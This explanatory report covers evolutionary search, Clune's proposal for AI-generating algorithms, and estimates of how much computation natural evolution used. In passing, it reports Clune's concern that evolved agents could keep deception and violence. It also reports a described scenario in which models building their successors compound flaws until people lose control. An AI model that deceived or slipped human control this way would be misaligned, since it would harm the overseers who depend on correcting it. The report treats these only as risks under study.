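# Evolutionary search as a route to general AI and the problem of its vast search space

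## The basic ideas of evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions and uses a test to choose which to keep. Engineers have used such algorithms since the 1960s, for tasks as different as shaping nozzles, scheduling crews and designing antennas. Because natural evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, some AI researchers hope that a similar process inside a computer could produce general AI, meaning software with nearly all the intellectual abilities of a person. The main obstacle is the enormous number of possible programs, most of which do nothing useful. The parts of a program also depend on one another, so a small change often breaks what already works.

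John Holland introduced one of the main kinds of evolutionary algorithm. He explained the motive in *Genetic Algorithms* (1992), complaining that computer scientists may spend months or years on a single algorithm, while organisms acquire far more versatile abilities through a process that nobody seems to direct. Holland and others set out to copy the bare mechanism of that process without the biology.

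### The loop

There are many kinds of evolutionary algorithm, but Corne and Lones (2018), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, find the same core process in all of them. Eiben and Smith (2003), in *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, set it out roughly like this:

```
make a population of random candidates
score each candidate
repeat until one is good enough or the budget runs out:
    select parents, favouring high scores
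    recombine pairs of parents to make children
    mutate the children
    score the children
    select the next population
```

The *population* is the set of candidates the program holds at one time, and each pass through the loop is a *generation*. *Fitness* is the score the program uses to compare candidates. *Mutation* makes a small random change to one candidate, and *crossover* (or recombination) builds a new candidate from pieces of two parents. The same loop works on antenna shapes, timetables or programs, provided that someone can specify how to vary and score them.

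Nearly every step involves chance. Even weak candidates usually keep a small probability of becoming parents because, as Eiben and Smith explain, a search that follows only the current best is too greedy and can stall early.

### One generation by hand

Roli, in *An introduction to evolutionary computation*, works through one generation of a small example. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, its fitness is the number of ones, and the goal is 11111111. The starting population is 00010110 (fitness 3), 00011100 (3), 11001011 (5) and 00001001 (2). Roli selects parents with probability proportional to fitness. The scores total 13, so at each draw the best string has a 5 in 13 chance of being chosen and the worst has a 2 in 13 chance.

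The first pair of parents is 00010110 and 11001011. Crossover cuts both after the sixth bit and swaps the tails. Mutation then flips each bit with probability 1/8, an average of one flip per string. The second pair happens to be two copies of 11001011, so crossover has no effect and any change comes from mutation.

| Parents | Child after crossover | Child after mutation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
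| 00010110 and 11001011 | 00010111 | 01010111 | 5 |
| 00010110 and 11001011 | 11001010 | 01000010 | 2 |
| 11001011 and 11001011 | 11001011 | 11001010 | 4 |
| 11001011 and 11001011 | 11001011 | 11001111 | 6 |

The four children replace the four parents. Total fitness has risen from 13 to 17 and the best score from 5 to 6, though with only four strings that could easily be luck. Mutations occurred regardless of their effect on fitness, and they reduced one child from four ones to two. Only selection pushed the population toward higher fitness. The old best string also disappeared because no exact copy survived mutation. The usual remedy is *elitism*, which carries the best few candidates over unchanged.

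Improvement gets harder as the search goes on. Suppose the goal is to maximize the number of ones in an eight-bit string. When the string has six ones, two of the eight possible single flips help and six hurt; with seven ones, only one helps. Eiben and Smith write that evolutionary algorithms typically improve quickly at first, then level off over a long period.

Designers must choose carefully how strongly to favour the best candidates. If selection is in proportion to fitness, one exceptional candidate can quickly take over the whole population. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, this is why the most common method is now the tournament, in which the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Larger tournaments favour the best candidates more strongly. If selection favours them too strongly, the candidates soon all look alike,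 which textbooks call *premature convergence*, and the program wastes computation scoring near-copies. Eiben and Schoenauer put scoring at 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, so the fitness evaluation is the natural unit for measuring how much computation an evolutionary search uses.

Researchers also argued for decades about crossover. Holland's school considered it the essential operator. Others did without it entirely, and some of them thought it harmful. Eiben and Schoenauer report agreement that crossover is useful for problems where part of one solution is still meaningful inside another, and that mutation alone may be enough for other problems.

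### Search spaces, encodings and landscapes

The *search space* is the set of all candidates that the program could in principle produce. Eight bits allow $2^8 = 256$ strings, and checking them all would be quicker than evolving anything. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. A hundred yes-or-no choices give $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, candidates, and a computer scoring a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Even a single 125-character line of code takes up 1,000 bits, which allow $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, candidates.

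These numbers rule out checking every possibility, but they do not by themselves rule out search. For example, if we start with a random string of 100 bits, flip one random bit at a time and keep only the flips that add a one, the string will be all ones after about 450 tries on average. This works because each bit adds to the score independently, so every partial success raises it. If instead the all-ones string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, the space would be the same size, but the scores would give the search no guidance and evolution would do no better than guessing. Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes, and much of the argument about evolving general AI is about where that problem falls.

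The size of the space also depends on the *encoding*, the rule that turns a stored description (the *genotype*) into a working solution (the *phenotype*). Eiben and Smith use the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are about 4.4 billion ways to put eight queens on 64 squares. Eiben and Smith store each candidate as an ordering of the numbers 1 to 8, where the nth number gives the row of the queen in the nth column. That leaves only the 40,320 boards with one queen in each row and column, which include every solution. The designer's knowledge of the problem made the space about 110,000 times smaller before the search began.

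Researchers often picture the search space as a *fitness landscape*, a terrain in which height is fitness and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. A *local optimum* is a hilltop that is not the highest, meaning a candidate that no single mutation improves, though better ones exist further away.

A simple example shows how such a trap arises. Suppose the goal is the number 16, candidates score higher the closer they are to it, and each candidate is encoded as a five-bit binary number. Then 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000. Flipping any one bit of 01111 gives 31, 7, 11, 13 or 14, all of which are further from 16 than 15 is. So 15 is a local optimum, and 16 is five flips away. If each bit flips with probability 1/5, all five flip together about once in 3,125 tries. If mutation adds or subtracts 1 instead, 16 is one step from 15, and 15 is no longer a local optimum. Roli summarizes this as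 "one operator, one landscape", meaning that the shape of the landscape depends on how candidates are varied as well as on the problem.

Hans-Paul Schwefel, a pioneer of the field, ran into the same problem in a 1965 thesis. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, recall that the search could stall at points where all the nearest positions were worse and the larger jumps that would have helped were too unlikely. This led to mutations drawn from a bell curve, which are mostly small but occasionally large.

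A population gives some protection against getting stuck at a local optimum, since its members can be near several optima at once and crossover can produce a child between or beyond them. But Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution*, note that in practice most surviving candidates in a simple algorithm of this kind drift towards a local optimum over time.

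### A score for each candidate, or a direction for each weight

Most present-day AI comes from a different kind of search. A *neural network* is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. A *weight* is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A *language model* is a large neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and code.

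The standard way to find good weights is *gradient descent*. The programmer defines an error $E$, for instance how badly the network predicts the next word. A procedure called backpropagation then computes, for every weight $w_i$, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}$$

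Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Evolution can also search for weights, but without the derivatives. In an example from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Neuroevolution*, the program tries 100 random sets of weights on a task, keeps the best 20, and fills the other 80 places with mutated recombinations of those 20. For a network with a million weights, one step of gradient descent uses a million derivatives, whereas one evolutionary trial returns a single score, which does not show which weights were responsible for it.

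The mathematician Alan Turing described this bottleneck before either method was in use. If a teacher can communicate with a learning machine only through rewards and punishments, Turing (1950) observed, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. (Turing imagined a child made to discover the text of a poem by twenty questions, with a blow for every "no".)

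The handicap grows with the size of the problem. Ingo Rechenberg's 1971 dissertation analysed the simplest case, with one parent and one child per generation, on two idealised landscapes. According to Beyer and Schwefel's summary, the expected progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables. Ten times as many weights would therefore require about ten times as many steps, even on these easy landscapes. Modern evolution strategies add random noise to a vector of numbers and shift the vector towards the perturbations that scored best. They find a rough direction for improvement by combining many scores, but each score requires a separate evaluation.

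In return, evolution works without a derivative. There is no usable derivative for the number of layers in a network or the text of a program. When a robot succeeds or fails after a thousand actions, the outcome gives very little indication of which action mattered. Evolution can still work in all these cases because each candidate can be given a score. Gradient descent, too, can get stuck in local optima.

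The opening chapter of *Neuroevolution* goes further and describes hill-climbing methods, including gradient descent, as limited to small, low-dimensional and regular search spaces. This is hard to reconcile with language models, which gradient descent trains with billions of weights and which the same chapter counts among the most important advances in AI. It seems more accurate to say that gradient descent usually needs far less computation where a good derivative exists, and that evolution is worth using where there is no derivative or the derivative is misleading.

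### History, and the question of cost

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report, excerpted in Langdon's bibliography of the field, Turing mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. Two years later he proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another, with changes to the machine standing in for mutation and the experimenter's judgement for natural selection. In June 1964 students in Rechenberg and Schwefel's circle in Berlin tested a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. They changed all the variables slightly at random and kept each change unless it made the result worse. According to Beyer and Schwefel, this worked better in the noisy, turbulent air than either adjusting one variable at a time or using a gradient-like method. In the United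 States Lawrence Fogel evolved simple automata during the same decade, and Holland developed genetic algorithms, the subject of a 1975 book. Neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, began in the late 1980s. John Koza's 1992 book on genetic programming, which evolves computer programs represented as trees, helped to open another branch as the older schools were recognising that they had been working on the same technique.

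Turing thought survival of the fittest was a slow way to measure advantages, and hoped an experimenter could speed it up by tracing the cause of a weakness and choosing a mutation to fix it. For most of the decades that followed, mutation stayed random and the results were mixed. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, written for a volume in Holland's honour, Toffoli (1999) concluded that genetic algorithms had found only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering. Language models now act somewhat like Turing's experimenter in *code evolution*, where they write the changes to a program in place of random edits.

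Optimists about evolutionary search point to natural evolution. Kenneth Stanley, a pioneer of neuroevolution, remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* that evolution produced photosynthesis, sight and human-level intelligence in one run of one algorithm. In the same article Jeff Clune, who proposes algorithms that generate both the learners and the worlds they learn in, argues that this kind of open-ended discovery is likely the fastest path to general AI. But Risto Miikkulainen, who was Stanley's doctoral adviser and co-wrote *Neuroevolution*, names the amount of computation as one of the method's biggest drawbacks. The total is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed to score each one. Counting the ones in a string takes almost no computation, but scoring a candidate for general intelligence might mean running it through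 a whole lifetime of learning.

Rudolph's *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* recounts that the first question Schwefel's adviser set for the 1965 thesis was whether the method beats classical ones when there are many variables. A larger version of that question is whether such a loop could find a general AI with a feasible amount of computation when it searches among possible minds instead of nozzle shapes.

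## The proposal to let an algorithm produce general AI

Clune (2019), then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed a research programme for searching among possible minds. *AI-GAs* contrasts two ways of reaching general AI. On the *manual path*, people discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (kinds of memory, methods of planning, rules for adjusting weights) and then combine them into a thinking machine. The alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, which learns both the building blocks and how they fit together. Clune thought that most AI researchers were on the manual path but rarely discussed how the building blocks would be combined.

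### Why combining the parts by hand is hard

Clune lists nearly sixty candidate blocks and calls the list very partial. He gives three reasons why combining them would be so difficult.

One difficulty is the number of combinations. If each of sixty blocks can be present or absent, there are $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, possible machines, even before anyone chooses between versions of a block or decides how to connect them. The blocks also interact in non-linear ways. A memory module that works well with one set of modules may fail with another, so choosing the best version of each part separately will not reliably produce the best whole. Finally, a machine with dozens or hundreds of parts is very hard to debug. Many of the parts would be neural networks whose inner workings nobody can easily read, so if the machine malfunctioned, its builders would struggle to tell which part to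 adjust.

The most ambitious attempts that Clune cites combined about six to thirteen blocks, and the researchers still could not work out what each block contributed. A machine with hundreds of blocks might need one large team working for years, much like the Apollo programme, but scientists advance their careers by working in small teams and publishing often.

An algorithm would face much the same obstacles. It would have just as many combinations to choose from, and changing one part would still disrupt the others. Clune bets that computation will become cheap enough for automated trial and error to overcome these obstacles. He also guesses that people need to identify fewer blocks to build a good search than to build an intelligent machine directly. People would still supply some blocks. For instance, they might decide that the learners are neural networks and that each environment holds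 a population of them.

### The three pillars

An AI-GA has to learn three things, which Clune calls pillars. The first is the learner's *architecture*, the layout of its units and connections. Automated architecture search was well under way in 2019 and had recently beaten human designs on ImageNet, a widely used test in which programs label photographs.

The second pillar is the learning algorithm. A slow *outer loop* searches over learners, and each learner learns within its lifetime in a fast *inner loop*. In one version, the outer loop searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to master a new task. Another version uses a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself. The network's weights stay fixed during its lifetime, so it can learn a new task only through changes in that activity. The outer loop adjusts the weights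 until the activity works as a good learning method. Clune accepts that the outer loop will waste a great deal of data and computation, as long as the learners it produces are quick, just as evolution slowly produced animals that learn fast.

The third pillar is generating environments, meaning the tasks and worlds in which the learner learns. Clune considers it the hardest and least studied of the three. A learner needs suitable tasks in a suitable order, and people could hardly write them all by hand. Agents that compete against copies of themselves get a curriculum automatically, which worked very well for Go. But the fixed rules of the game limit what they can learn, and an agent that only plays virtual football will never learn to write poetry or do science.

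Clune thinks that rewarding environments for making learners more intelligent would fail for a goal as distant as general AI, even if someone could measure intelligence. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail equally, so the tests would give no guidance. Even a score that varies can mislead. Engineers rewarded for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came from radar technology.

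Clune therefore prefers *open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed end point. The algorithm would keep inventing challenges and solutions to them, much as gazelles created an opening for cheetahs. An early system of this kind, POET, paired simulated walking robots with obstacle courses that changed as the robots improved. Clune admits he has no settled answer about what makes an environment worth keeping. His best suggestion is to reward an environment if agents from other environments find it neither too easy nor too hard and master it faster than beginners do.

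The proposal depends heavily on general AI eventually turning up among the solutions. Clune himself points out that an open-ended algorithm might generate endless innovations in music without ever producing a general AI. Natural evolution shows that such a process can lead to intelligence, but we can infer little from one case about how often that happens or how long it usually takes.

### Clune's grounds, and his doubts

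The main argument for the AI-GA path comes from the history of the field. For decades people tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the whole task from data and did better. Clune expects learned methods of learning to replace hand-designed ones too.

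He also argues that an AI-GA could make use of almost any amount of computation. He follows Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who observed that simple methods that can use growing computation tend to outperform others in the long run. Small teams could also start at once, without waiting for the field to finish finding the blocks.

Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but stressed that he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual path, which needs less computation, to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of an AI-GA getting there first would justify a corresponding share of research effort.

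Clune also insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", since evolution is only one of the optimizers that could run the outer loop. If the whole inner loop is differentiable, gradient descent can pass through it and adjust the outer loop's settings. Other candidates are reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to decide what to try next but works poorly with many variables. Clune also had a tactical reason to avoid the label, because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss the proposal by association. His point is fair for the first two pillars, but most of what the paper recommends for the third, such as niches, populations and mutated copies of environments, comes from evolutionary computation. That part of the plan is at risk if evolutionary search scales badly.

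Clune considered this path more dangerous than the manual one because researchers would be deliberately trying to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to ours. They might put the right ingredients together and realize it only afterwards. They would also have less control over the resulting AI's values. If they imitated the competition of natural selection, violence and deception might help agents survive, and the resulting AI might keep those traits. If the simulated agents can feel, they could also suffer on a large scale. Clune published the proposal anyway, reasoning that someone will take this path if it is the fastest, and that society should know about it beforehand.

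### A process simpler than its products

Two years earlier, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, had presented open-ended search as a grand challenge in its own right, with AI as one possible result among many. Their optimism rests on the idea that a process can be simpler than what it produces. A human brain has trillions of connections, but the evolutionary process that made it may be fairly short to describe, so programming the process might be easier than engineering a brain. Such a program may well be short, but we can't infer from its length how long it would have to run, because even very short programs can take astronomically long to reach a result.

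Stanley and colleagues write that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge or get stuck. Even the ones that reward novelty run out of new things to find, because a maze has only so many places to go and a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues think these algorithms lack a key ingredient because they find new solutions without creating new problems. In nature the same event can do both, as when trees evolved as one way of surviving and then made giraffes possible.

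It is also hard to tell when a system is open-ended. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed statistics for measuring this, and an artificial world called Geb later passed the most demanding level of the test. Yet observers of such worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest. The authors suspect that part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because what counts as an innovation depends on who is judging. For example, gears improve a bicycle only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

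### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the judge into the definition. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, programs or strategies. An observer watches the sequence and keeps updating a model that predicts what will come next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts. The system is *novel* if there is always something less predictable further ahead:

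$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random noise is not open-ended because, once the observer has learned the overall statistics of the noise, no future frame is more surprising than the rest. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels do not help to predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

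AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended under this definition when the observer is human. People could study its moves and get better at playing against it, while further training kept giving it strategies that beat them. But it could only play Go. An agent called AdA, trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over roughly that period. *Foundation models* are large networks trained on very broad data, and language models are the best-known kind. They are general but not open-ended by the same definition, because they learn from a fixed dataset, and an observer able to model that dataset would eventually stop being surprised.

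The authors also argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would by definition do things no human can, and people acquire new knowledge through open-ended invention. They doubt that a fixed dataset could teach this, since written records rarely show in detail how ideas developed, and a discoverer has to keep adapting to what it has already found. They suggest combining the two kinds of system. For instance, a language model could propose changes to earlier solutions and judge which results are interesting enough to pursue.

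The argument is stronger as a claim about the finished system than as a claim about how to build it. A system might learn from a fixed dataset and then make discoveries, as students do after a fixed syllabus. Hughes and colleagues grant that a suitable dataset could exist in principle, and claim only that nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance, which is an empirical question. They also expected progress from scaling training on passively collected data to level off soon.

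### The forecast in late 2026

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are language models, and Clune's three pillars contributed little to them. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes, all current frontier models use the Transformer. Researchers at Google designed this architecture by hand and published it in 2017. People also chose the learning algorithm, gradient descent. Most of the training data is text that people wrote, although companies now add a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

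The success of the manual path counts against Clune's forecast but does not refute it, because he expected that path to lead for some years. The great obstacle he saw on it, combining hundreds of separate modules, mattered much less than he feared because nobody had to do it. By training on text, language models acquired a good deal of several building blocks on his list, including planning, causal reasoning, communication and theory of mind (working out what others believe). In 2019 he had grouped text generation with Go and image recognition as tasks on which no amount of computation would suddenly produce a sentient machine. Sentience is a separate question, but text proved a far broader training ground than Go because people write about almost everything.

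The trends Clune relied on continued. Learned skills replaced hand-made ones, and the methods that could use more computation won. But gradient descent on human text used it very well, so these trends gave no special reason to prefer an AI-GA. Clune left some room for this outcome, writing that if a few simple principles proved to be enough, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like the manual path and would validate his approach. Counting language models as a success for him on that basis seems too generous, since the same paper calls all three pillars essential and people still do most of the work of each.

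The prediction by Hughes and colleagues is harder to evaluate because companies stopped relying on passive data alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the abilities it can measure have so far kept rising along the same trend.

Clune's broader expectation, that machines would take over the design of learning systems, looks much better. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it faster. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

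In a less tightly specified project, agents built on Claude studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so in Clune's terms people were still supplying the environment. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

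Models are getting better at judging what to try next, but from a lower level. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, models beat the human only about 20% of the time.

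METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much AI assistance speeds up Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

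Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones.

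This process resembles Clune's outer loop, since one generation of learners helps design the next. Unlike an AI-GA, it starts from an enormous amount of human knowledge and pursues goals that people set. It also works on a few expensive models at a time, whereas Clune imagined large populations spread over many environments. It therefore provides little evidence about whether open-ended search from simple beginnings would work.

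The safety worry still applies to it. Clune thought the manual path was safer partly because its builders would understand the pieces, though he conceded that people might not be able to understand large networks on either path. Anthropic now describes a possible future in which rare flaws in today's models compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control. The company says AI cannot yet design and build its own successor unaided. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

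## What natural evolution proves and how much computation it used

Clune's hopes for open-ended search rest partly on the evolution of life on Earth, the only known case in which such a process produced general intelligence. That case is good evidence that general AI is possible, but whether people could have enough computing power to repeat the search depends on how much computation nature used and how much luck was involved.

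### The argument and its premises

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people can probably produce human-level AI before long, because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without miracles. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

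Hardly any scientist disputes the first premise, which by itself proves that some arrangement of matter is generally intelligent and that a process without foresight can arrive at it. The inference that engineers could do the same is much less secure. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this inference.

According to the *argument from problem difficulty*, evolution's success shows that intelligent designs are not too hard to find, so engineers should be able to find one by some method. This assumes that engineers are not much worse at the problem than evolution was, which needs separate evidence. Someone who believed that engineers could solve even problems that were too hard for evolution would not need the evolutionary argument.

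In the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, people repeat evolution's search on a computer. They don't have to understand intelligence to do this, but they do need to supply as much selection as our ancestors went through. This version matters more for the proposals in this report, and whether it succeeds depends on how much computation that selection would take.

Both versions also require evolution to have been what Shulman and Bostrom call "non-hard", meaning roughly that a planet like Earth has a reasonable chance of producing intelligence. The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not establish this, for reasons explained after the numbers.

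### Counting the operations

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, Biological Anchors, used this unit. One of its "anchors" was the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, on the assumption that our search methods might be about as efficient as natural selection.

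Cotra multiplied two rough guesses. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or about $10^{16}$ seconds. For the amount of computation going on at any moment, Cotra looked at nematodes, tiny worms that are extremely numerous. About $10^{21}$ of them are alive at a time, and Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, which makes $10^{25}$ altogether. (Seven billion humans at $10^{15}$ each would add $7 \times 10^{24}$, but for most of history there were far fewer people.) The total is

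$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

By comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more. A forecast on the forum LessWrong, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026. Evolution's total is about 200 trillion times the Epoch figure and nearly 80 trillion times the LessWrong one.

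The largest data centre in Epoch's database has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, the centre would need more than four trillion years to perform $10^{41}$ FLOP.

Epoch also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in roughly twenty years. But much of the growth came from companies spending more, and they can't keep multiplying budgets that are already in the billions. Shulman and Bostrom found that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. If progress depended on cheaper hardware alone, closing the gap at that pace would take about 95 years.

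### An earlier and wider estimate

Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate in 2012, starting from insects. They assigned each of the world's $10^{19}$ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, then multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, giving $10^{25}$ neurons. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of those neurons' activity in one year.

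The answer depends mostly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and an electrically realistic one takes about 1.2 million. More detailed models could take a thousand to ten thousand times as much as the realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons together could take a hundred to a thousand times less than the very simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second, sustained for the year.

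The lower end of the range, $10^{31}$ FLOP per second, looks like a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model takes about 1 FLOP per second, so running $10^{25}$ neurons at a billion times their natural speed would take $10^{34}$. Over a year, that comes to about $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's total. The top of the range comes to about $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP over a year.

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed $10^{16}$ FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would not close the gap between available computing power and what evolution used, and that special hardware or longer runs would add only a few more factors of ten.

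They also thought that a designed search could be far less wasteful than nature. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, and in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection was driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra added that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability.

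An engineer could avoid some of this waste, but nobody knows how much. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The argument from evolutionary algorithms might need savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it could succeed. Their doubt seems justified. A search that merely copied nature is out of reach, so anyone proposing a practical search has to explain where the savings will come from.

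### A ceiling from sunlight

The energy available to evolution also limits how much computation it could have used. Ege Erdil estimated how much energy Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Living things are much less efficient than that, so in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body and the human brain instead. This gave upper bounds of $2 \times 10^{40}$ and $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate and four to six orders of magnitude below the bound from Landauer's principle.

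These lower ceilings are hard to reproduce. Earth intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, or roughly $2 \times 10^{33}$ joules over Cotra's $10^{16}$ seconds. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight would support about $10^{47}$ FLOP. Getting $6 \times 10^{40}$ would require counting only about a millionth of the energy. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft they had not fully checked, and it would be unwise to treat $2 \times 10^{40}$ as a firm ceiling.

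### The price of a world

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation counts neurons but leaves out the environment that stimulates them. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. A program that repeats evolution would likewise have to compute what every animal sees, touches and eats.

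Sempere does not know how rich that world would have to be. The game Minecraft runs on about 500 billion FLOP per second, which is very little by these standards. At the other extreme, one planned supercomputer for simulating just the atmosphere costs £1.2 billion, and a realistic simulation of Earth would have to include much more than the atmosphere.

Commenters on the post considered whether simulating the environment would change the total. If the neurons take $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, another $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the environment would barely change it. Earth's surface is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so this would provide nearly $10^{10}$ FLOP per second for each square metre. A plot ten metres on a side would have about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card, enough for quite a detailed simulation.

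The same total of $10^{41}$ FLOP looks much less adequate when divided among $10^{21}$ nematodes, because each gets only about 4,000 FLOP per second. Giving each worm the computing power of a modest graphics card, $10^{11}$ FLOP per second, would raise the total to about $10^{48}$ FLOP. The plots would also have to exchange information about animals, weather and food, and delays in these exchanges could slow the whole simulation.

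A search for intelligence may not need such a world. Cotra expected the learner to use more computation than its environment in most cases, because supplying text takes almost none and some abstract mathematical worlds are very rich but take little to run. Shulman and Bostrom likewise thought it unlikely that the best place to evolve intelligence would closely resemble nature. These guesses are reasonable, but they weaken the appeal to evolution, because nature's success shows only that intelligence can evolve in a world like ours, not that it would evolve in a substitute that takes less computation.

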